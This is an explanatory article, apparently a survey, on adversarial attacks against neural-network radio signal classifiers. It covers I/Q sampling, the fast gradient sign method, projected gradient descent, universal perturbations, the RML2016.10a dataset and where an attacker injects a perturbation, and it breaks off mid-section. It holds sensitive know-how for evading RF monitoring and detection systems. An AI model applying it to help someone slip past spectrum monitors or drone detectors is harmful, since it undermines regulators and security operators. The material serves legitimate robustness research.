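# Adversarial examples against radio-frequency and other signal-monitoring models

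## What are signal-monitoring models, and what is an adversarial example?

A signal-monitoring model is a program, usually a neural network, that labels a stretch of recorded signal. The label may identify how a radio transmission encodes its data, which device sent it, or whether a frequency band is in use. Such models are useful to regulators, armed forces and wireless networks, and similar ones monitor heart traces and machine vibrations. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered by a small, calculated amount so that a model gives the wrong label. The idea comes from image recognition. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an image classifier called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after the researchers added a pattern too faint to see.

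Radio signals differ from photographs in several ways that could help or hinder an attacker. Most of these differences result from how a receiver produces the numbers that the model takes as input.

### From a radio wave to a network's input

A transmitter sends a carrier, which is a sine wave at a fixed frequency, and conveys data by varying the wave's amplitude, its frequency or its phase (how far through its cycle the wave is at a given moment). The carrier may oscillate a billion times a second and holds no information of its own, so the receiver strips it away. Ijaz and Aafaq (2026), in *HFEMCNet*, set out the usual steps. The receiver multiplies the incoming voltage by a cosine at the carrier frequency and, in a parallel branch, by a sine. If the wave has amplitude A and phase φ, the cosine branch gives

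$$A\cos(2\pi f_c t+\varphi)\cdot\cos(2\pi f_c t)=\tfrac{A}{2}\cos\varphi+\tfrac{A}{2}\cos(4\pi f_c t+\varphi).$$

The second term oscillates at twice the carrier frequency, so a low-pass filter removes it and leaves a signal proportional to A cos φ. The sine branch likewise gives a signal proportional to A sin φ, apart from a sign. A converter then measures both branches at regular intervals. Each pair of measurements is one I/Q sample, with the in-phase value I[n] from the cosine branch and the quadrature value Q[n] from the sine branch. Engineers usually write the pair as one complex number, I[n] + jQ[n].

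Each sample needs two numbers because, with only one, a weak wave could look the same as a strong wave measured at a phase where its value is small. The two numbers place the sample at a point on a plane. The point's distance from the origin gives the amplitude, and its angle gives the phase. Many digital modulations are agreed sets of points on this plane. BPSK uses two opposite points, so each transmitted point, or symbol, stands for one bit. QPSK uses four points at equal distance from the origin. 16-QAM uses a grid of sixteen points, so each symbol stands for four bits.

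The points arrive displaced from where the transmitter put them. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, list four causes. The two devices' oscillators differ slightly, which rotates the whole pattern. Their clocks also differ, so the samples fall at the wrong moments. Reflections from buildings and vehicles arrive late and overlap with the direct signal, and the receiver's electronics add noise. Together these effects are called the channel, and a monitoring model has to give the right label despite them.

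The simplest way to feed such a signal to a network is to arrange N consecutive samples in an array with two rows, one for I and one for Q. O'Shea and colleagues gave this array to a convolutional network, the type then standard for images, as if it were an image two pixels high and N pixels wide. O'Shea and West (2016) point out in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* that a network that handles I and Q as separate channels loses the built-in relation between them that makes amplitude and phase easy to read. The network must then learn rotations of the signal from examples, although they are trivial in complex arithmetic.

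The other common input is a spectrogram. Software makes one by cutting the recording into short windows, computing the strength of each frequency in each window with a Fourier transform, and laying the results side by side, so that one axis is time, the other is frequency and brightness stands for power. This kind of spectrogram discards the phase. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machine learning for radio, describes signal detectors that convert I/Q samples into these "waterfall" images to apply image-recognition methods directly. Some networks combine raw samples with frequency data. The one that Ijaz and Aafaq built reads the samples alongside the magnitudes of their Fourier transform. The choice of input also matters to an attacker, because anything added to the signal reaches a raw-sample network unchanged but reaches a spectrogram network only after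 a Fourier transform and a squaring of the magnitudes.

### What the models are for

Modulation classification, the task of recognising how a transmission encodes its data, has drawn the most research. A receiver needs to know the modulation to decode a signal, and someone who only wants to know what is on the air can use it as a clue to the type of transmitter. Before neural networks, engineers designed statistics that separate one modulation from another and passed them to a simpler classifier. O'Shea and colleagues compared neural networks with traditional classifiers that used 32 such statistics. At low signal strength, their best convolutional network performed as well as the traditional classifiers did with a signal 2.5 to 5 decibels stronger. Above a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 decibels, the two performed similarly. Wong and colleagues note that neural-network modulation classifiers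 were already in commercial products by 2020.

Radio fingerprinting identifies which device sent a signal. This is possible because no two transmitters are quite identical. Their amplifiers distort signals a little differently, and their I and Q branches are never perfectly balanced. Wong and colleagues explain that these differences exist even between units of the same model made together on the same production line, and that they are harder to find in high-quality military transmitters than in cheap connected devices. A fingerprinting model therefore relies on tiny deviations that a modulation classifier should ignore in favor of the signal's large-scale pattern.

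Signal detection means finding transmissions in a wide band and marking where each begins and ends in time and frequency. Drone detectors also identify the signals they find. Many drones exchange control commands and video with their operators by radio, and a model can learn to tell those links from Wi-Fi or other nearby traffic. Spectrum sensing broadly means learning what is happening in a band. Its most common narrow use is to decide whether a channel is free, so that a radio without a licence for that channel can borrow it. Mistaking a busy channel for a free one causes interference with the licensed user, while the opposite error leaves the channel unused.

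### Decibels

Radio engineers compare powers on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of a power P₁ to a power P₂, in decibels (dB), is 10 log₁₀(P₁/P₂), so equal powers give 0 dB and every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so a signal at −10 dB relative to another has 10% of its power and about 32% of its amplitude, while one at −20 dB has 1% of the power and 10% of the amplitude.

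Three ratios come up constantly in work on attacks. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the signal with the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, one of the first demonstrations of such attacks on a radio model, added two more: the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), which compares the attacker's addition with the signal, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which compares it with the noise. In decibels,

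$$\mathrm{PNR}=\mathrm{PSR}+\mathrm{SNR}.$$

For example, if the signal is 10 dB above the noise and the PSR is −20 dB, the PNR is −10 dB, so the perturbation has a tenth of the noise's power.

### An adversarial example as an optimisation problem

A classifier with parameters θ turns an input x into one score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score, l(x). The adversarial perturbation for x is the smallest change r that moves the output to some other class:

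$$\min_{r}\ \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad l(x+r)\neq l(x).$$

The symbol ‖r‖₂ denotes the ordinary length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Work on images often measures a perturbation by its largest entry instead, written ‖r‖∞, because bounding it limits how far any one pixel can change. Sadeghi and Larsson regard the ordinary length as the natural measure for radio because its square is proportional to the power the attacker must supply.

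Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so attackers instead fix a budget ε for the size of r and look for the perturbation within that budget that most increases the loss L(θ, x, y), which measures the network's error on an input x with true label y. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters θ to adjust them and lower the loss, whereas an attack leaves the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to adjust the input and raise the loss.

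The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Every entry of the input moves by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that entry. In an I/Q recording that means every I value and every Q value changes by the same amount. When the budget is one of power, a variant that Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, give in their review suits the problem better. It keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries and scales the whole to length ε:

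$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2}.$$

The 2014 paper attributes the success of this crude step to neural networks behaving almost linearly over short distances. In a linear model, many tiny changes in the right directions add up. The size of this effect can be roughly calculated for an input of 256 numbers, 128 each of I and Q, if the loss is assumed to be exactly linear near that input. A perturbation along the gradient uses all its power to change the loss. White noise spreads its power evenly over all 256 dimensions, so on average only 1/256 of it falls along the gradient, and the noise would need 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to change the loss by the same amount. Real networks are not exactly linear, so the figure is only a guide, but it shows how a model that copes well with noise can fail under a much weaker perturbation computed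 for it.

The one-step method has an obvious weakness, which is that the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method's inventors designed it for speed and never meant it to find the smallest perturbation. Projected gradient descent, the standard stronger attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made standard,

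$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size, S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and Π is a projection: if a step leaves the permitted region around the original x, the projection returns the result to the nearest point inside it. When the budget limits the largest entry, this amounts to clipping each entry. When it limits power, it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is ε again. The attack often begins from a random point within the budget. For a single step from x itself, with α equal to ε, the formula reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

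Both methods need the exact input. That is a reasonable thing to ask when an attacker holds an image file, and a strange one when the input is a radio signal that is still arriving, because by the time an attacker has recorded it and computed a gradient, it has gone past. A universal perturbation avoids the difficulty. It is a single r, computed in advance, that causes errors on as many inputs as possible:

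$$\max_{r}\ \Pr_{x}\big[\,l(x+r)\neq l(x)\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert r\rVert_2\le\varepsilon.$$

The original method for images goes repeatedly through a set of sample inputs, finds a perturbation for each and builds up the universal one from these. Sadeghi and Larsson proposed a shortcut. They compute the gradient of the loss at each of N sample inputs, scale each gradient to length one, stack the results as the rows of a matrix and take the matrix's first principal direction v₁, the direction that the gradients have most in common. The perturbation is then

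$$r=\varepsilon\,v_1.$$

All these formulas describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label t, so that, say, a classifier mistakes 16-QAM for 64-QAM. The change to the mathematics is small, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) makes plain by setting the two versions side by side: the attacker replaces the true label with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants:

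$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)\big).$$

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute the gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and commonly trains a surrogate model for the same task, builds the perturbation on that, and hopes it transfers to the target. Many black-box attacks on image classifiers use an online service that answers queries. Adesina and colleagues observe that a radio attacker usually has no such service and must infer the model's decisions from how the other side's radios behave. They add that white-box knowledge includes more in radio than in vision. If the perturbation has to travel through the air, the attacker needs to know the channel between the attacking transmitter and the receiver as well as the model.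 A direct-access attack, where the attacker changes the numbers just before they enter the model, avoids this problem, and much of the early research assumed such access. Poisoning, which means tampering with the model's training data, is a different attack.

### RML2016.10a and VT-CNN2

Much of the evidence on radio classifiers comes from one small network and one dataset, RML2016.10a, which O'Shea and West released in 2016. They made the dataset entirely in software with GNU Radio, an open-source toolkit for building radios on a computer. As source data, they used the works of Shakespeare for the digital modulations, scrambled so that all symbols were equally likely, and an episode of the podcast *Serial* for the analogue ones. The software modulated this material, passed it through a simulated channel with drifting oscillators and clocks, reflections, fading and noise, and cut the result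 into short pieces, each scaled to the same energy.

The dataset holds 220,000 examples, with 1,000 for each of 11 modulations at each of 20 noise levels, from an SNR of −20 dB to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. Eight of the modulations are digital (BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, 16-QAM, 64-QAM, PAM4, GFSK and CPFSK) and three are analogue (AM-DSB, AM-SSB and wideband FM). Each example has only 128 complex samples, stored as a 2 × 128 array. In an earlier release with the same example length, O'Shea and colleagues counted between 8 and 16 symbols in each example, so a 64-QAM example would include at most a quarter of the modulation's 64 constellation points.

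Some of the errors that models make on this data are unavoidable because different modulations can produce the same signal. The four points of QPSK are also points of 8PSK, so a short stretch of 8PSK that uses only those four looks exactly like QPSK. When the speaker in the podcast pauses, wideband FM and AM-DSB both reduce to a bare carrier. O'Shea and colleagues concluded from such cases in the earlier release that 100% accuracy was unlikely even with a strong signal.

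How well a classifier does depends above all on the noise. Ijaz and Aafaq ran 14 networks, old and new, on RML2016.10a:

| SNR | Accuracy across the 14 networks |
|---|---|
| −20 dB | 9 to 10% |
| −10 dB | 15 to 25% |
| 0 dB | 73 to 90% |
| 18 dB | 76 to 93% |

Random guessing among 11 classes is 9% accurate, so at −20 dB none of the networks has learned anything useful. An attack can do no damage at that level, and averaging results over all noise levels mixes successful attacks on working classifiers with cases where the classifier already failed without an attack. Results at a stated signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), preferably 0 dB or above, are much easier to interpret.

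VT-CNN2 is the example classifier that O'Shea and West published with the data. It has four layers, in a design that O'Shea and colleagues had introduced a few months earlier. The first layer applies 256 short filters to the I and Q rows separately, and the second combines the rows with 80 filters that span both. The third is a fully connected layer of 256 neurons, and the last gives a score for each of the 11 modulations. Its designers chose this depth because networks of about that size did well on simple image sets such as handwritten digits. They trained it in about 23 minutes on a single graphics card and reported an accuracy of 87.4% on the earlier release of the data. That figure is sometimes wrongly attributed to RML2016.10a. O'Shea and West stated that they had not tuned the network for the new data.

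VT-CNN2 is a modest target, a small, untuned network trained on simulated data, and attack papers use it mostly because it is convenient. Sadeghi and Larsson say they chose the network and dataset because both the code and the data were public. Other researchers also used the data, and RML2016.10a appears in 9 of the 18 entries in Adesina and colleagues' table of attacks on modulation classifiers. A larger successor, RML2018.01A, has 24 modulations and more than 2.5 million examples of 1,024 samples each, but it has not replaced the older set. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) still tests on both. DeepSig, which hosts both datasets, now offers them for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to make new ones from real signals, which are in short supply.

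## How are attacks on image classifiers adapted to radio signals?

Gradient methods run on radio recordings without modification, because a radio classifier has a gradient for each I or Q value just as an image classifier has one for each pixel. Researchers adapting them to radio still had to decide how to limit the perturbation, how to attack a signal they could not record in advance, and what to compare the attack with, since a radio attacker can always transmit plain noise. Sadeghi and Larsson made these decisions in 2018, and other researchers still use their algorithms.

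### The least power that changes the label

Sadeghi and Larsson limit the perturbation's power instead of the largest change to any number, which affects its best shape as well as its size. The fast gradient sign method puts as much power into numbers that barely affect the label as into those that matter most, whereas a step along the gradient concentrates power where the model is most sensitive. For a linear model with normally distributed weights, the sign method needs about 2 dB more power for the same effect.

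They also saw two faults in the usual one-step attack. It spends the whole budget even when less would do, and its targeted version aims at a single wrong class, which may be a hard one to reach. Their algorithm takes each class t in turn, computes the gradient of the loss for that class, and looks for the smallest step towards it that changes the label:

$$r_t=-\varepsilon_t\,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)\rVert_2}.$$

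The algorithm finds ε_t by bisection. It first tries half of the largest permitted size, then three quarters if the model still gives the right label, or one quarter if the label has changed. Seven trials determine ε_t with an error of at most 1% of the maximum. Any wrong label counts as a success, even if it isn't class t. After going through all the classes, the algorithm keeps the direction with the smallest ε_t.

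The result is only an estimate of the true minimum, because each direction comes from a single gradient computed at the original signal, and bisection relies on the assumption that once a step is large enough to change the label, every larger step changes it too.

Even so, VT-CNN2 misclassified every example at each of the three signal-to-noise ratios Sadeghi and Larsson tested once the PNR was near 0 dB, meaning that the perturbation had about the same power as the noise already in the recording. Accuracy fell considerably even when the perturbation was ten or more times weaker than the noise. The result is more impressive at a higher SNR, because the perturbation is then weaker relative to the signal. At an SNR of 10 dB, a PNR of 0 dB corresponds to a PSR of −10 dB, so the attacker needs a tenth of the signal's power, whereas at an SNR of 0 dB the perturbation is as powerful as the signal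 itself.

### One perturbation for many signals

An attacker with a transmitter could rarely use this method, because it requires the exact recording in advance, the model's weights, and perfect timing, so that each number in the perturbation lines up with the matching number in the signal. Sadeghi and Larsson then relaxed all three conditions, starting with the recording.

The standard way to build a universal perturbation is slow because it runs a complete attack on each sample input, but researchers in radio fingerprinting still use it. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), the algorithm adds the perturbation built so far to a recording, then uses an attack called DeepFool to find the adjustment that moves the recording to the surrogate model's decision boundary, where the label changes. It adds this adjustment to the perturbation,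 checks the total against a size limit, and repeats until the surrogate mislabels the recording or a fixed number of attempts runs out. It then goes on to the next recording.

The shortcut that Sadeghi and Larsson proposed needs only one gradient per recording. For normalised gradients g₁, …, g_N, its direction v₁ is the one that solves

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert_2=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i\cdot v)^2.$$

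A simple average of the gradients could be close to zero. If every sample of a BPSK signal changes sign, the result is another valid BPSK signal, and a classifier that treats the two alike has opposite gradients at them. These gradients cancel in an average, but both add to a sum of squares. However, the sum of squares doesn't determine the sign of v₁. A small step along v₁ raises the loss for some recordings and lowers it for others, and the algorithm has no rule for choosing between v₁ and −v₁.

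With 50 sample recordings at an SNR of 10 dB, the calculation took 0.3 seconds. The image method took from 20.5 seconds at a PSR of −10 dB to 30.5 seconds at −20 dB, and its perturbations fooled the network less often.

At a PSR of −10 dB, the new universal perturbation cut VT-CNN2's accuracy by half. Sadeghi and Larsson found that jamming with Gaussian noise of the same power did far less damage. This is expected when the original signal is strong. If the SNR is 10 dB, the jamming doubles the noise power and lowers the SNR to 7 dB, and networks trained on this dataset lose little accuracy between those two levels. Their training data included noise at many strengths but nothing like the perturbation.

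Sadeghi and Larsson built a perturbation without using VT-CNN2's weights by computing it on a surrogate model of a quite different design, which had only fully connected layers, with hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024, 1,024, 512 and 128 neurons. They also dropped the assumption of perfect timing by shifting the perturbation by a random number of samples, wrapping the end around to the start. The shifted perturbation from the surrogate did nearly as much damage as an unshifted one computed on VT-CNN2.

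The tolerance to shifts helps an attacker who cannot tell when a recording will begin. Sadeghi and Larsson report this tolerance but do not explain it. A plausible reason is that the classifier must recognise a signal wherever the recording starts, so a direction in which many recordings are vulnerable is unlikely to depend on exact timing.

These tests still favored the attacker. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, point out that the black-box attacker had all of the target's training data, and that no channel altered the perturbation before it reached the model. In effect, Sadeghi and Larsson added the perturbation inside the receiver's computer.

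### How much better than noise?

Flowers and colleagues treat direct access as a way to measure a classifier's worst case, but consider it unrealistic for most radio attacks because the attacker must already have broken into the receiver's signal processing. There are exceptions. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, mention Open-RAN, in which mobile networks combine components from several vendors. Recorded samples pass between these components and may sit in storage, where someone could alter them without transmitting anything.

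For their own direct-access tests, Flowers and colleagues trained a network much like VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. They first had to express the step size ε as a power. They scaled the signal so that each symbol had an energy of 1. The sign method changes both I and Q by ε, which adds an energy of 2ε² to each complex sample, or 2kε² to a symbol that lasts k samples. Setting this equal to the desired ratio gives

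$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{10^{\mathrm{PSR}/10}}{2k}}.$$

The signals had no added channel noise. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB, the attack pushed accuracy below random guessing. Gaussian noise had to be 8 dB stronger, at a PSR of about −2 dB, to do the same. Even at −30 dB, where the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power, the attack reduced accuracy more than Gaussian noise did.

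An advantage of 8 dB means that the attacker needs about a sixth of the power. This is substantial but well below the 24 dB that a linear model predicts for 256 inputs, or about 22 dB after allowing for the inefficiency of the sign method. Much of the shortfall probably comes from the size of the step. At a PSR of −10 dB, the perturbation has 32% of the signal's amplitude, and the gradient at the original signal may poorly predict the classifier's behavior that far away, so projected gradient descent should do better.

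Single examples show how irregularly the network behaves over such distances. Flowers and colleagues took one signal of each type and raised the PSR from −40 dB to 0 dB in steps of 1 dB, recording the difference between the true class's score and the highest score of any other class. The 16-QAM example changed label at a PSR of about −30 dB, and the BPSK example at about −15 dB. At equal power, the points of 16-QAM lie much closer together than those of BPSK, so a smaller change can make a 16-QAM signal resemble a neighbouring modulation. At 0 dB, however, the network was again close to labelling the 16-QAM signal correctly, with 64-QAM only narrowly ahead. More power had made the attack less effective, which a bisection search assumes cannot happen.

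The errors also stayed within one family of modulations. As the perturbation grew, the network misclassified the BPSK signal as modulations with more and more points on the I/Q plane, but not as a frequency-based modulation such as GFSK. A targeted attack is therefore likely to be harder when the target modulation belongs to a different family.

Noise could undo some of the attacks. When Flowers and colleagues added noise with about half the power of the perturbation to the BPSK example at a PSR of −10 dB, the network's average output again favoured the correct label. The same treatment made the network's output for a QPSK example less stable but did not correct it, and it had no such effect on the 8PSK and 16-QAM examples.

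### Longer recordings

A classifier given more of a signal should be more accurate, but each extra sample also gives the attacker another value to change. To find out which effect matters more, Flowers and colleagues generated new data with five modulations (BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM), signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 20 dB and small carrier frequency errors. They trained three copies of their network that differed only in input length (128, 256 or 512 samples).

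Without an attack, longer inputs gave higher accuracy at every noise level. The 512-sample network became less accurate than the 256-sample network once the PSR rose above −55 dB, where the perturbation has about three millionths of the signal's power. Above −15 dB the ranking was fully reversed, with the 128-sample network the most accurate and the 512-sample network the least. At the same PSR, the longest input received four times as much perturbation energy as the shortest, but also four times as much signal energy, so the extra perturbation energy did not make the reversal inevitable.

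A designer who expects attacks therefore has a reason to avoid very long inputs. However, the experiment covers only one architecture and a one-step attack, and the reversal at −15 dB occurs where all three networks already perform poorly.

### The comparison with images

The same question of input size arises when radio results are set beside the best-known result in vision. At a PSR of −10 dB, with 8 samples per symbol, the formula gives a step size of

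$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{16}}\approx 0.079.$$

The step that changed the image classifier's label from panda to gibbon was 0.007, about 11 times smaller than the radio step. Flowers and colleagues note that the image classifier took at least 196,608 numbers as input (256 × 256 pixels in three colours), while the radio classifier took 256.

A linear model shows why this could matter. Suppose that the score in favour of the correct label is a weighted sum of the n inputs, w·x. The sign method lowers this score by

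$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert w_i\rvert=\varepsilon\,n\,\bar w,$$

where w̄ is the average size of a weight. The image has 768 times as many inputs as the radio signal. If the average weight were the same in both models, a step 768 times smaller would lower the image classifier's score by as much, which would turn 0.079 into 0.0001. It may be more realistic to assume that weights shrink as inputs multiply, so that the length of w stays fixed. In that case the factor is the square root of 768, about 28, and the equivalent step is 0.003. Both versions predict a larger gap than the real one, so the number of inputs could in principle explain all of it.

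An important objection to this argument is that the score the attacker has to overcome, w·x, is also a sum over n inputs. If every input adds its share of evidence for the right label, the score grows as fast as the attacker's power to reduce it, so the attacker needs the same step size however large n is. Extra inputs help the attacker only if the model gives weight to inputs that contribute little evidence. In either case, the attacker's advantage over random noise still grows with n.

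In the experiment with longer recordings, networks with more inputs lost more accuracy at equal PSR, so their scores for the right label did not rise as fast as their exposure. But a longer recording contains more symbols, while a larger image often shows the same scene in finer detail, with neighbouring pixels that are nearly the same, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

The two step sizes are also on different scales. The figure of 0.079 comes from scaling each symbol to an energy of 1, which makes the typical I or Q value 0.25. If Flowers and colleagues had instead scaled the complex samples to an average power of 1, the same perturbation would have had a step size of 0.22. Pixel values follow a different convention. If the panda's pixels had a root-mean-square value of 0.5, its perturbation would have had a PSR of about −37 dB, but much of the signal power in that ratio would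 come from the picture's overall brightness.

The figures also measure different things. The panda figure comes from one image chosen as an illustration, whereas 0.079 is the step that brought average accuracy over many radio signals below chance. The single 16-QAM example that changed label at −30 dB needed a step of only 0.008. When that example is compared with the panda, radio classifiers no longer look much harder to fool, although the scales still differ. Flowers and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because the two classification tasks are so different.

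### Newer networks and datasets

More recently, researchers have tried the same attacks on larger architectures. Many of these come from image or language processing, such as residual networks, which have shortcut connections that let data skip groups of layers, and transformers, which split the recording into pieces and learn how much each piece should influence the others.

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2023, attacked a transformer trained on RML2016.10a. They set the strength by PNR, which takes some care because a recording x contains noise as well as signal. Its total power is SNR + 1 times the noise power, so the permitted length of the perturbation is

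$$\varepsilon=\lVert x\rVert_2\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+1}},$$

with both ratios as plain numbers instead of decibels. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of −10 dB, the perturbation's length is 9.5% of the recording's, and the PSR is −20 dB. The gains that the paper reports for its defence imply that the undefended transformer was about 55% accurate under a one-step attack and 37% accurate under projected gradient descent. Taking many small steps thus cost the model a further 17 or 18 percentage points at no extra power.

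Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, raised the PNR to 0 dB at the same SNR, for a PSR of −10 dB. With this stronger perturbation, projected gradient descent succeeded almost every time against an undefended transformer and against three models with existing defences. VT-CNN2 had failed at the same PNR in 2018, so changing the architecture gave no protection at that strength.

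Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, used a different dataset, HisarMod2019.1, which has 26 modulations, five types of simulated channel and 1,024 samples per example. They tested five attacks on ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers, using signals with an SNR of 18 dB, and measured how often each attack changed a correct label to a wrong one. With no filter in front of the classifier, each succeeded between 92% and 98% of the time at a PSR of −20 dB.

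| Model and data | Attack | SNR | PSR | Result without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, RML2016.10a | One step | 10 dB | −20 dB | 55% accuracy |
| Transformer, RML2016.10a | Projected gradient descent | 10 dB | −20 dB | 37% accuracy |
| Vision transformer, RML2016.10a | Projected gradient descent | 10 dB | −10 dB | Almost every attack succeeds |
| ResNet18, HisarMod2019.1 | Fast gradient sign method | 18 dB | −20 dB | 92% of correct labels change |
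| ResNet18, HisarMod2019.1 | Projected gradient descent | 18 dB | −20 dB | 98% of correct labels change |

At −20 dB, ResNet18 did much worse than the transformer. Its inputs were eight times as long, so this result fits the finding that longer recordings are more vulnerable to attack. But ResNet18 also had to distinguish more than twice as many modulations, including similar ones such as 128-QAM and 256-QAM, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

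Other recent figures are harder to place on this scale. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic trained a residual network to separate six types of signal, which they generated at high SNR with the TorchSig software library. Projected gradient descent, limited to changing each number in a signal by at most 0.1, reduced the network's accuracy from 100% to about 33%, compared with 17% for guessing. They do not state how they scaled the signals. If each complex sample had an average power of 1, this limit would allow a PSR of at most −17 dB.

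Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, tested seven attacks on a residual network, using signals from the 24 modulations in the RML2018.01A dataset at an SNR of 10 dB. One was AutoAttack, a standard test in vision research that combines four attacks. The tables give accuracy only after a defence had cleaned the signals. At the setting used for the main comparison, accuracy was 70% without an attack and between 23% and 47% under the four attacks that limit the largest change to any single value in the signal, including AutoAttack.

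The universal perturbation from 2018 is still in use. Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, use it alongside four attacks from computer vision and build perturbations on eleven surrogate models. They describe it as following the main direction of variation in the data, whereas Sadeghi and Larsson used the main direction of the gradients, which is generally different. In the 2025 paper's hardest test, a classifier trained on clean signals from RML2016.10a had to label perturbed signals from RML2018.01A, using seven modulations that the datasets share. It was wrong 79.6% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 85.7% of the time. Because the dataset and the perturbation changed together, the attack's share of the errors can't be determined from this test.

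## What counts as a small perturbation when no person looks at the signal?

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually call a perturbation small if a person would not notice it, and they approximate that judgement by limiting how much the pixels change. People don't normally look at the samples that enter a radio classifier, and looking would help little because channel noise makes every received waveform irregular. *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2023) shows a clean spectrogram beside a perturbed one that looks almost the same, and uses the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) as an objective measure. In *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019) noted that radio had no definition of an imperceptible perturbation. They proposed that the intended receiver should be able to remove such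 a perturbation with its filters or error-correcting codes, so that the bit error rate stays close to that of a normal signal.

Other researchers limit the perturbation's power, keep it inside the signal's frequency band, or try to make it resemble noise. Each idea can enter the attacker's optimisation problem as a separate limit:

$$\max_r\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x+r+n_M,\,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}$$

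$$\lVert x+r\rVert_2^2\le P,\qquad \mathrm{BER}(x+r)\le\eta,\qquad \frac{E_{\text{out}}(r)}{E(r)}\le\kappa,\qquad D(p_1\Vert p_0)\le\delta.$$

Here n_M is the noise at the monitor, which the attacker must average over because it can't be known in advance. P is the transmitter's power limit, BER is the bit error rate at the intended receiver, and E_out(r) is the part of the perturbation's energy E(r) that lies outside the signal's band. D is the relative entropy, which measures how far p₁, the distribution of received samples with the perturbation, departs from p₀, the distribution without it. Published attacks impose some of these limits and ignore others, so a perturbation that is small in one paper may be large by another's standard.

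### Where the perturbation enters

Which limits matter depends on the attacker's position. Flowers and colleagues distinguish three: direct access, self-protection and cover. In self-protection, the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal before sending it. In cover, a separate device transmits the perturbation, which combines with the signal at the monitor's antenna. If each channel only scales and rotates what passes through it, with factors h from the main transmitter and g from the separate device, the monitor (M) and the intended receiver (R) get these inputs:

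| Position | At the monitor | At the intended receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | $h_M x+n_M+r$ | $h_R x+n_R$ |
| Self-protection | $h_M(x+r)+n_M$ | $h_R(x+r)+n_R$ |
| Cover | $h_M x+g_M r+n_M$ | $h_R x+g_R r+n_R$ |

A direct-access attack doesn't affect the intended receiver, so bit errors are irrelevant. A self-protecting sender can't perturb the monitor's signal more than the receiver's, because in this simple model the perturbation arrives everywhere at the same strength relative to the signal. A covering device can do better by pointing a directional antenna at the monitor, which makes g_M large and g_R small. Flowers and colleagues add that one such device could protect several cheap transmitters with little power to spare. But it cannot synchronize its perturbation with their signals, so the perturbation has to work at any time shift. Flowers and colleagues tested the other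 two positions and left the covering device to later work.

Self-protection also uses transmit power. *Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification* (2020) notes that a sender at its power limit must reduce the signal's power to add a perturbation. The loss is modest for weak perturbations, about 0.4 dB at a PSR of −10 dB and 1.5 dB at −4 dB. The paper proposes filtering the signal to mislead the classifier instead of adding a perturbation.

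### Bit errors at the intended receiver

Flowers and colleagues measured the bit errors that result when a sender perturbs its own signals to evade a classifier. They generated the perturbations with the fast gradient sign method, using full knowledge of the classifier, which was trained on RML2016.10a. They then passed the perturbed signals through simulated noise to the classifier and to an ordinary receiver without error correction.
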